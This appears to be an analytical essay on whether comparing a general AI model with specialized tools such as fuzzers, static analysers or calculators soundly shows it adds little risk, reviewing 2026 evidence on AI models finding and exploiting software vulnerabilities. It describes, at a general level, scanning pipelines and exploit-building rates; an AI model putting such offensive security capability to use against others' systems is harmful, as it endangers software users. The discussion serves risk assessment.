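# When Is Comparing a General AI System to a Specialized Tool a Sound Argument About Risk?

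## The argument and its premises

A general AI system can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. Large language models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT are the usual examples, since a single model can translate a letter, draft a contract and write software. When such a system turns out to be good at something that could do harm, people often respond that a specialized tool, meaning software built for one kind of task, has done the same thing for years. A calculator already does arithmetic. A fuzzer already finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones crash it. A synthesis planner already works out how to make a given molecule from chemicals that can be bought. The comparison argument concludes that because the tool already does the task, the general system's skill at it adds little danger.

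The argument appeared in public debate in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break into software), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to a group of business partners but did not release it to the public. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was sceptical, noting that Anthropic had offered no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates (how often the model flagged sound code as faulty).

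Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, went further and argued that the capability was not new. He cited 2024 tests in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities it was given, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. Those vulnerabilities were already known, and Newport granted that Mythos also finds new ones. But Anthropic's security team had already used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities. On a standard cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%, which Newport considered solid, incremental progress.

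Newport compares Mythos only with other language models, never with a specialized tool such as a fuzzer. His baseline, Opus 4.6, was only a little older than Mythos, and he accepts that language models have caused serious security concerns. If Opus 4.6 was already a hazard, Mythos's resemblance to it is not very reassuring. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, came closer to the pure form of the argument. After a test of Mythos on curl's code, he concluded, in a passage that AI Productivity quotes, that he had no evidence of it finding issues to a higher degree than earlier tools.

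Khlaaf's objection differs from Newport's and Stenberg's because she asks for a comparison that nobody had published and does not predict its result. If Anthropic had published one showing that Mythos found ten times as many real flaws as the best existing tool, it would have answered her objection and made the alarm better founded. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes the same request. Anthropic had reported 89% agreement between its contractors' severity ratings and the model's, but the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output remained unknown, and a model that produces thousands of false finds along with its real ones still needs skilled people to sort them. The claim that existing tools are as good as Mythos is easy to confuse with the claim that Anthropic has not shown that Mythos beats them, but it needs its own evidence.

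### What counts as general, and what counts as a task

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. It contrasts these with narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. There is no direct measure of generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a proxy. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission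 singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other kind of output brings so wide a range of abilities.

A model's actual range of tasks overrides the proxy. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 operations training a model only to transcribe speech. The model produces text and uses ten times the threshold amount of compute, but the European Commission would still not call it general. Nor would it count a model of the same size that only plays chess or only models the weather. A model below the threshold can also qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks; the European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) had earlier tried to define generality through "distinct tasks", and examined four ways of using them to classify a system: by quantity, performance, adaptability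 and emergence.

Some systems fall between general and specialized. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules, which sounds like a very specialized task. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless list it as general-purpose, since researchers can adapt models of this type to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design new peptides. It would not meet the Commission's proxy, because it generates neither language nor pictures. For the comparison argument, the label matters less than what else each of the two systems being compared can do.

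The word "task" also needs care. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a task-specific system as one whose developers start with a set of inputs and the correct output for each, and train the system to reproduce that mapping. To test it, they hold back some of the examples, run the system on them and count the errors. They know what the system is for and what inputs it will meet, and another team can repeat the test and get the same result. A general system has no such target. Its developers first train it to predict missing words, and evaluators then test it with benchmarks for broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the connection between these benchmarks and real work "often quite tenuous". So a fuzzer's record and a language model's benchmark score may both be described as "finding bugs" but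 measure rather different things. Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried Mythos on more than fifty of their own code repositories and found it hard to compare cleanly even with earlier models, because Mythos was "a different kind of tool doing a different kind of work".

Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Bengio and colleagues use that definition, as does the AI Act in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A system can therefore raise risk by making a familiar harm more likely or a rare one worse. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, and the AI Act covers systems with "varying levels" of it. A scaffold is the software that developers put around a model to give it instructions, tools, memory and checks. The *International AI Safety Report* gives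 the example of a model with access to an external calculator app. As this example shows, a specialized tool can become part of the general system that someone is comparing it with.

### The argument in standard form

People seldom spell the comparison argument out. Written in full, it has four premises.

1. The specialized tool does the same task at least as well as the general system.
2. The same people can use the tool, at similar cost and effort.
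3. The risk with the tool in the world is known and acceptable.
4. The general system's skill adds risk only through that task.

Therefore the general system's skill at the task adds little risk.

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let R(tool) be the risk in a world that has the tool, and R(both) the risk in a world that has the tool and the general system's skill as well. The added risk, which the policy literature calls marginal risk, is then

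R(both) − R(tool) = D(task) + D(other),

where D(task) is whatever the system adds by doing the task and D(other) is whatever its skill adds by any other route. Premises 1 and 2 keep D(task) small. Anyone who might misuse the system for this task could have got the same result from the tool, for about the same money and trouble. Both premises are necessary: a superb tool that takes five years of training to operate leaves most people where they were, and a language model that does the job on request does not. Premise 4 sets D(other) to zero.

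Premise 3 is not part of the subtraction. If a tool has already made the world dangerous, a second way of doing the same thing may add very little risk. But that small increase does not show that there is nothing to worry about, which is what the person who raised the concern wanted to know. The premise also requires that the tool's risk, R(tool), be known. If nobody has measured it, a confident claim about the difference is mostly guesswork.

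In ordinary debate, speakers usually state premise 1 and leave listeners to infer the other three. As a result, people confuse the comparison argument with three similar claims.

One claim is that the skill is not new. This is Newport's main point about Mythos, and it may well be historically correct. But risk depends on the probability and severity of harm, not on the age of the skill. A decades-old skill can become dangerous once it is easy to use, and a new one can be harmless. By Newport's own account, the number of unknown vulnerabilities found rose from more than 500 with Opus 4.6 to thousands with Mythos. Whether that increase changes the risk depends on who gets to use the model and how fast programmers can repair the flaws.

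The comparison can also be used to argue that a skill shows no intelligence. "A calculator can do that" is a good reply to someone who calls a model brilliant for multiplying two numbers, but this conclusion has no bearing on harm. If a program finds a hole in a bank's software by trying ten million random inputs, the bank is as exposed as if the program had found it by insight.

The last claim, that the system as a whole is safe, does the most damage in practice. Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. That definition covers everything the system does, while the comparison argument covers only one skill. A model could be no better than a fuzzer at finding bugs and still give somebody dangerous help with chemistry. To show that the whole system is safe this way, one would have to repeat the argument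 for each of its skills, with a suitable tool for each, and premise 4 would have to hold every time.

### When a likeness is worth something

When a speaker offers only premise 1, the argument is one from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: a source S is like a target T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or something similar. Here the source is the fuzzer and the target is Mythos. The known similarity is that both find bugs, and the further feature is that the world copes well enough with the fuzzer.

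The strength of an argument from analogy depends mostly on whether the similarities are relevant to the conclusion, rather than on how many there are. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion, unless we know it to be irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example of an irrelevant resemblance. "Has the same color as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments: each thing bears the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and it passes along a chain. Swans of the same color are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments probably are too, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with grouping.

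Courts draw the same distinction. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, because the maker owed a duty of care to a consumer who had no chance to inspect the product. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair brought down a lift. Another court refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane. Lifts resemble cranes much more than they resemble ginger beer, but the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. That difference outweighed the mechanical similarity because the duty depended on the injured person having had no chance to inspect the product.

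Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) turned this into a two-part test. In the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries across. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. The philosopher Mary Hesse had earlier proposed a stricter rule, under which an analogy fails once we learn that the target lacks an essential property of the source. For example, physicists had modelled heat as the flow of a fluid, and on her account the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. But what counts as essential varies with the conclusion one wants to draw, which Bartha's test allows for and Hesse's rule does not.

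Applying Bartha's test to fuzzers means explaining why people tolerate them. One possible reason is that finding bugs mostly helps the programmers who then fix them. That reason would also apply to any other bug-finder, including Mythos. Another possible reason is that a fuzzer only produces a crash, and a skilled person has to turn the crash into a working attack. That reason wouldn't apply to a system that can also write the attack, and Anthropic's announcement was about exploiting vulnerabilities as well as finding them. Fuzzers and Mythos both find bugs under either explanation, so whether this similarity supports the conclusion depends on which explanation is correct. Deciding that requires facts about fuzzers, attackers and programmers that the comparison alone doesn't provide.

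Kenny Easwaran observes in *By Parallel Reasoning*, his review of Bartha's book, that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people tend to use them where they do not yet understand a subject well enough for anything better. Aristotle's argument from example already contained a remedy, which is to find the general claim the example depends on and state it as a premise, so that the rest follows by deduction. In the comparison argument, premises 2, 3 and 4 are the unstated claims. Writing out all four premises lets a doubter say which one is false.

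### The pocket calculator

In the easiest case, someone is alarmed that a new language model multiplies ten-digit numbers without a mistake, and someone else replies that a pocket calculator does the same.

The first premise holds. The task is to take two numbers and an operation and return a third number. Every input has one correct answer, and a calculator gives it every time within the limits of its display. Developers who want reliable sums from a model often give it a calculator app, which suggests that the calculator is better at arithmetic. But the premise depends on keeping the task this small. To work out how much paint a house needs, somebody has to decide what to measure and which numbers to multiply, and a calculator can't make those decisions.

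The second premise clearly holds for calculators. They cost almost nothing, a child can use one, and they need no account or internet connection. Anyone who might want to multiply numbers for a harmful purpose has been able to do so for decades.

The third does too. Bombs and frauds take arithmetic, as do bridges and tax returns, but being unable to do arithmetic hardly ever stops a criminal. People have had half a century to see the effects of cheap calculators, and no government tries to keep them from anyone who might misuse them.

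The fourth premise holds as long as the skill is only arithmetic. If a model gets its sums right because a developer connected it to a calculator app, and it uses the app only for sums, it has gained the app's ability and nothing else. In this case the comparison argument is sound, and the model's ability to multiply adds practically no risk.

The fourth premise seems trivial for a calculator, which has no other abilities for its arithmetic to affect. A general system does have other abilities, so the premise can fail in three ways, even when the tool satisfies the first three premises as easily as a calculator does. First, the training that made a model good at one kind of task may also change its skill or conduct on others (transfer). Second, a system may combine several skills or tools, each harmless by itself, into a chain that achieves what none of them does alone (composition). Third,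 a general system with a scaffold may choose and carry out steps that its user never thought of (autonomy), whereas a person decides what to type into a calculator, and a chess engine chooses only its moves on the board.

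## Does the tool do the same task? The case of computer code

Computer code is a harder test of premise 1 than arithmetic, where everyone agrees on what goes into a calculator and what should come out. Programmers have had excellent tools for writing code and finding bugs for decades, so there is nearly always an older tool to compare with a language model. Whether the two do the same task depends on what each takes as input and what it produces.

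### Three tools that write code

A compiler translates a program that somebody has already written in a language such as C into instructions that a processor can run. It needs a complete and exact program as input. If the programmer forgot to include a password check, the compiled program won't have one either.

A completion tool runs in the programmer's editor and uses the code around the cursor to propose the next few words or lines. The programmer has already decided what the program is for and how its parts fit together, and can read each suggestion before accepting it.

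A coding agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it read files, edit them and run programs. It takes a whole project and an often vague request in ordinary language. It has to work out what the request means and which files matter, and it can write code that joins other programs together. If it succeeds, it delivers a changed project that passes its tests.

A compiler can't replace an agent, even though it produces more code in a second than the agent does in a day and makes far fewer mistakes. It needs a finished program as input, and the agent's job is to write that program. The fact that compilers already write code therefore doesn't support premise 1.

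The gap is smallest when the agent also starts from a finished program. In November 2026, a version of curl appeared that AI agents had translated from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg counted 185,000 lines of C in the original and 340,000 lines of Rust in the translation, which took about three weeks and a reported $8,600. He was not very impressed, because models had trained on curl's code for years, and its documentation and thousands of tests amounted to a perfect specification of the result. Translating a program under those conditions is fairly close to a compiler's task. During the same three weeks, curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs that remain in the translation, which a compiler could not have done.

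### What fuzzers and static analysers deliver

To use a fuzzer, a programmer first picks an entry point, a place where the program takes in data, such as the routine that opens a video file. The fuzzer returns a set of inputs that crash the program. Anyone can replay a crash, so false alarms are rare. But the fuzzer doesn't explain what went wrong, and it misses any fault its inputs don't trigger. Coverage is also uneven because some parts of a program are much harder to reach this way than others, according to *The zero-days are numbered* by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has fuzzed it for years.

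A static analyser reads source code without running it and lists the lines that seem to break rules written by its makers, such as a rule that user input must be checked before it reaches a database command. It gives the same answer every time and can cover code that no fuzzer reaches. But it often can't tell whether a suspicious line could do harm, so many of its warnings are false. AISLE's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* cites a 2022 study by Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner in which static analysers scored near 95% on artificial tests but did much worse on flaws in real software. AISLE sells an AI system that competes with these analysers, though it had no part in the study.

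A language model reviews code more like a human does. Stenberg, whose project runs both fuzzers and static analysers, lists the differences in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se. AI tools can detect when a comment contradicts its code, or when the code violates a network protocol's specification. They can use details of third-party libraries, and they typically explain a flaw well and can often propose a fix. He considers them significantly better than any traditional analyser, although every flaw they have found in curl was of a familiar kind.

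*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, reports that Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for most browsers, phones and streaming services. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like FFmpeg, and PiunikaWeb (2026) relays Anthropic's figure that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. A line can run millions of times on ordinary values and fail only on one rare combination. A fuzzer has to hit that combination by chance, while a reader who understands what the line is for can work it out. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to use it. The case is therefore only weak evidence of danger, though it is good evidence that Mythos and fuzzers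 find different flaws.

Anthropic also tested its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that fuzzes important open-source software. It ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases, grade 2 in about 100, and grade 3 in one. Mythos produced 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5. Fuzzers had already tested these projects, so most of the crashes were presumably ones that fuzzing had missed. But the test compared language models only with each other. Ranking Mythos against a fuzzer would require running the fuzzer from the same entry points on the same budget.

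### AISLE's test

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, published the best-known argument that cheaper systems already match Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in each of the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. He extracted the function (a short, self-contained block of code) containing each flaw and gave it to eight small or cheap models. Each model got one question and no tools. The questions often included hints, such as which values come from outside or which numerical behaviour to consider.

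All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Only one model recovered the whole OpenBSD analysis. A reader then pointed out that one of the successful models also reported a vulnerability in the corrected FreeBSD code. Fort tested the other models on the corrected code too and published the results.

| Model | Flawed FreeBSD function | Corrected FreeBSD function: times the model rightly called it safe | OpenBSD function: Fort's grade |
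|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | found | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | found | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | found | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | found | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | found | no result | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | found | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | found | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | found | 2 of 3 | F |

The strength of the evidence in the first column depends on the middle one. Let s be the share of flawed functions that a system flags and f the share of sound functions that it flags. Once the system flags a function, the odds that the function is flawed are s/f times what they were before. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the flawed function and the corrected one three times out of three each, so the ratio is 1 and its alarm carried no information on this function. The same is true of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1. Fort accepts that his prompt probably encouraged the models to look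 for a flaw.

False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on a single function. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a system catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises about 510 alarms, of which about 500 are false.

Fort is open about all of this. He describes security work as a pipeline: deciding where to look, spotting the flaw, sorting real finds from false ones, writing the repair and perhaps building an attack. His test covered the second stage, and he calls the scores an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided scan. Many people who cited AISLE's test left out that qualification. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, so a cheap model will do once good software has narrowed the search. Vidoc Security, another vendor, retested the public cases with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6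 and reached a similar view.

Testing only whether a system recognises a flaw can overstate how many flaws it would deliver in practice. Let a be the chance that the system looks in the right place, b the chance that it then recognises the flaw, and c the chance that the find survives when real flaws are sorted from false ones. The chance of a useful report is a × b × c. Giving the system the flawed function sets a to 1, and ending the test at its answer leaves out c. A model that recognises every flaw it looks at, but looks in the right place one time in ten and loses half its real finds among the false ones, will deliver one flaw in twenty.

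### Whole files and whole projects

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning products, tested how models perform when they have to do part of the search themselves. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers gave five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) the entire file that contained each of the same two flaws. Each model had eight tries per file. A model named the right function as its main finding in three of the 80 runs, and no run produced a complete analysis.

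When the researchers provided only the function, as AISLE had, the scores rose sharply. GPT-5.4 identified how the FreeBSD flaw worked in all eight runs, up from two with the whole file. Opus 4.6 rose from none to all eight, although with the whole file it had mentioned the right function as an afterthought seven times. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Opus gave one complete answer and Gemini missed the flaw every time. DeepSeek R1 once named every component of the flaw but then concluded that the code was safe.

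Anthropic's own set-up starts at an even earlier stage. Carlini and colleagues put a whole project in an isolated container and asked Mythos, in a single paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and then each copy of it focused on one file. A copy could run the program to check for suspected bugs and try again. It then either reported that it had found nothing or submitted a bug report with a demonstration, and another copy judged whether the bug was real and important. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them out.

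Semgrep's whole-file test is nearer to this than AISLE's, but it was much less generous in the number of attempts. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000. The run that found the showcased flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If a system has a chance p of finding a flaw on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of finding it at least once in n tries is

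1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 1% chance of finding the flaw on each try, it has about an 8% chance of finding it at least once in eight tries and about a 95% chance in 300. So eight misses don't show that a model couldn't find the flaw on Anthropic's budget. Semgrep did not run Mythos, so nobody knows how it would have scored in eight tries. Semgrep's test did show that AISLE's result doesn't extend from a single function to a whole file. Matching Mythos at one stage of the pipeline doesn't show that a model matches it at the others.

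### Results from real projects

Both sides can also point to what happened when developers used these systems on their own software. Sceptics usually cite curl. In May 2026 Stenberg received a report on curl's 178,000 lines of code that someone with access to Mythos had produced for him. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team reviewed them for some hours and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

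Stenberg saw no clear advantage for Mythos over earlier tools, by which he mainly meant AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, all of which are AI products. Over the previous eight to ten months, those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg says they also ran first and found the easy bugs. His verdict is therefore decent evidence that Mythos was not much better than other AI tools on this code, but it is no evidence that a fuzzer can do the same work. He says in the same post that traditional analysers can't.

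It would be natural to think that curl simply had few flaws left. But by late May the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record, and by November it had confirmed 81 for the year. Early that month a new Anthropic service called OSS Scanner sent Stenberg 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. As daniel.haxx.se records, his team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its proposed repair would have created the flaw it warned of. The scanner had found something real in 41 of 45 cases, but only one in nine was a security problem. (The curl team had recently raised its bar for what counts as one.)

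Evidence from Firefox suggests the opposite. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423, all fixed in a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, roughly a third with Mythos, a third with other models and a third with other techniques such as fuzzing. Fuzzing and similar methods therefore found around 37 of the bugs fixed that month, even though the team had long experience with them. Some of the bugs that Mythos found were 15 or 20 years old and were in heavily fuzzed code.

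The Firefox numbers are less helpful for comparing Mythos with older models. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes, which Anthropic often compares with the 271. But between the two, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing software, and it credits the improvement to both better models and better scaffolding. A high rating also doesn't mean that an attacker could use the bug, since Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and doesn't try to build an attack.

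Anthropic shared Mythos with selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. By 22 May 2026, the model had listed 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, most of them from six outside security firms, had by then checked 1,752 of the candidates that Mythos rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% of these were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

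Those are good rates for any bug-finder, but they may not hold for the unchecked candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cites a warning from Echo, a software supply-chain company, that the reviewers probably did not receive a random sample and that more than 21,000 candidates had had no outside check. The severity ratings were less reliable. Among the flaws with public identifiers by then, Mythos had rated eight critical, and only one kept that rating.

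Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, developers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245, which made him doubt the company's claim that about 91% are real. These counts can't confirm or refute that claim, since 2,096 reports were still with developers and a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false alarm. But among the flaws that both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the developers only 51.3%. Bruce Schneier, a security writer who reportedly advises AISLE, goes further. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds "something fishy about the data" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He is right that details are missing, but their absence doesn't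 show that the other models are as good.

### AISLE's reply

AISLE's first test left out the search, so Fort built a simple scanner to do it, described in *System Over Model*. The scanner sends every file in a project to a cheap model, asks the model for flaws, and then has it review its own answers several times. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models each found the flaw in at least one of three runs, and two found it every time. On the corrected file, they reported the old flaw only once in 18 runs, a large improvement over the first test.

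Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of candidates survived the automatic review. His team examined the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants and reported several real bugs. One was a memory flaw about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's developers have since confirmed and fixed, according to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*. The model fees for all this came to under $100, excluding staff time. Fort admits that such a simple scanner would probably miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full product had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He also does not report that the scanner rediscovered the harder OpenBSD flaw.

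An outside re-run partly supports Fort. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two free models. Both missed the known flaw on the first pass and usually caught it on later ones. False positives were the bigger problem. One model's run ended with 30 findings marked valid, but a check by hand showed that only one was real, and it was a different bug. An extra step, which asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each flaw, cut the 30 findings to five and kept the known flaw when given it. This gain came from better software around an unchanged model, as Fort's thesis predicts, but the person who designed the step knew which flaw it had to keep.

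AISLE's later record is stronger evidence than either experiment, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE and Anthropic are each publicly credited with three FreeBSD vulnerabilities. AISLE found its three after Anthropic's showcase. It also found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed over three releases, and at least five in curl. In the one OpenSSL release that credited both companies, AISLE was credited with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Public credits are an imperfect measure, since they depend on where each company looked and Anthropic had thousands of finds that it had not yet published. Still, on heavily inspected software, AISLE's claim to have matched Mythos at finding flaws is credible, though Fort does not claim that AISLE matched it at building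 attacks.

Both companies have money at stake. AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort says matters most, and it gains if customers believe they don't need the most expensive model. Anthropic sells access to its models and a scanning product called Claude Security, so it gains if customers think the most expensive model is necessary.

### Two kinds of comparator

A fuzzer and AISLE's product are both specialized tools, but matching Mythos would mean something different for each. A fuzzer has no general abilities, so if fuzzers or static analysers found what Mythos finds, the task would not need a general system and the comparison argument's first premise would hold. The FFmpeg example, the Firefox figures and Stenberg's experience are all evidence that they don't, at least for the flaws that remain after years of fuzzing.

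AISLE's product is built for one task, but it relies on language models that can do many. The small models in Fort's tests, such as Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120b, are general systems too. When such a product matches Mythos, the ability has spread well beyond one company, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to withhold Mythos. But the match doesn't show that generality is irrelevant, because the product would lose most of its capability without the general models.

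In the comparison argument, R(tool) would then already include the risk from general systems. Subtracting it gives the risk that one more general system adds to the others, but does not address worries about how general models as a class have affected software security.

Fort rejects the contrast between a narrow tool and a general model. He argues that building for a single problem is an advantage, and compares AISLE with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He is right that the software around the model contributes a lot to the results. The comparison with AlphaFold is less convincing, because AISLE adapts widely available language models. Much of what Stenberg values in AI tools, such as checking code against its comments and published protocols, also depends on reading ordinary English. Anthropic attributes Mythos's skill to general improvements, not to training for security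 work.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The two systems should start from the same input. If Mythos gets a whole project, the tool compared with it should too, whether that is a fuzzer, a static analyser or a cheap model in a good scaffold. The tool may narrow the search by any automatic means, but a person who already knows where the flaw is should not narrow it.

Hints need the same care, because someone who knows the answer can unintentionally give it away in the wording of a question, and a model's training data may include a published flaw. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues moved from known flaws to ones nobody had discovered. A comparison on undiscovered flaws takes longer to score, but neither side can benefit from a leaked answer.

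The budget should cover computing, repeated runs and the hours that people spend sorting the results. A single run can be misleading because results vary. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, from the security company Tenable, reports that the number and ranking of Mythos's findings varied by as much as 30% between runs in more than 500 hours of testing. Traditional scanners gave identical results each time and cost much less to run. The order of testing also matters, because the easy bugs are already gone when the second system tests the same code.

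A comparison should count false alarms, and the same judge should count them for both sides. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, a later Semgrep benchmark, tested one class of flaw, in which a program lets a user open records that belong to somebody else. Mythos came 15th out of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, behind a free model that cost $4.29 a run. But a language model judged Mythos's answers, while a fixed matching rule judged the others. Mythos was also running inside Anthropic's scanning product, which looks for many classes of flaw at once. Because of these differences, the test can't establish the ranking, though it may well be right.

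Finally, the systems should deliver the same end product. A fuzzer produces a crash and a static analyser produces a warning, while Mythos can produce a working attack. In one Anthropic test, which started from known crashes in part of Firefox, Opus 4.6 built a working attack twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos did so 181 times in 250. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's defences and that nobody outside the company has repeated the test. Even so, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build attacks worried Anthropic most during its internal testing. AISLE's product doesn't build attacks, so we can't judge from its record at finding flaws whether a specialized tool already does this.

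## Can the same people use it?

Premise 2, that the same people can use the tool at similar cost and effort, needs its own evidence. Benchmarks compare the outputs of two systems but don't measure who can get a result from each one, or how much money and effort that takes.

### Four costs of use

When people say a specialized tool is hard to use, they usually mean that it takes skill. Anyone can download a fuzzer for free, but it takes a programmer to use one. Biological design software requires more expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) describes this expertise as a barrier to misuse by non-experts, though AI agents that can run the tools may lower it.

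Users need money for licences, computing and repeated attempts. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, which any government could afford but many hobbyists could not. Users also need time, both to learn a tool and to run it. If a tool takes a year to master, a newcomer needs that year before getting an answer that an expert can get in a minute.

Access depends on the owner's permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an unusually clear example, because the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 blocks fewer of them, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted, so a person who fails the vetting can't use it, however skilled, rich or patient they are.

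These requirements can partly replace one another. A government with money can hire skilled people, and a student with years to spare can learn the skills. So premise 2 may hold for a state weapons programme, which could run either system, but fail for a person working alone.

### Ceiling and breadth of access

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help to design proteins and other biological molecules. Sandbrink argued that language models mainly widen access, so that more people can do what is already possible, while biological design tools mainly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm that the most capable people could do. Much of the later debate relies on this distinction.

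He set this out in a two-by-two table, assuming nobody has added safeguards. With neither kind of system, most people can't obtain dangerous biological agents, and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. Language models alone give more people access to existing capabilities. Design tools alone increase the harm those few actors could cause. With both, more people could cause that greater harm.

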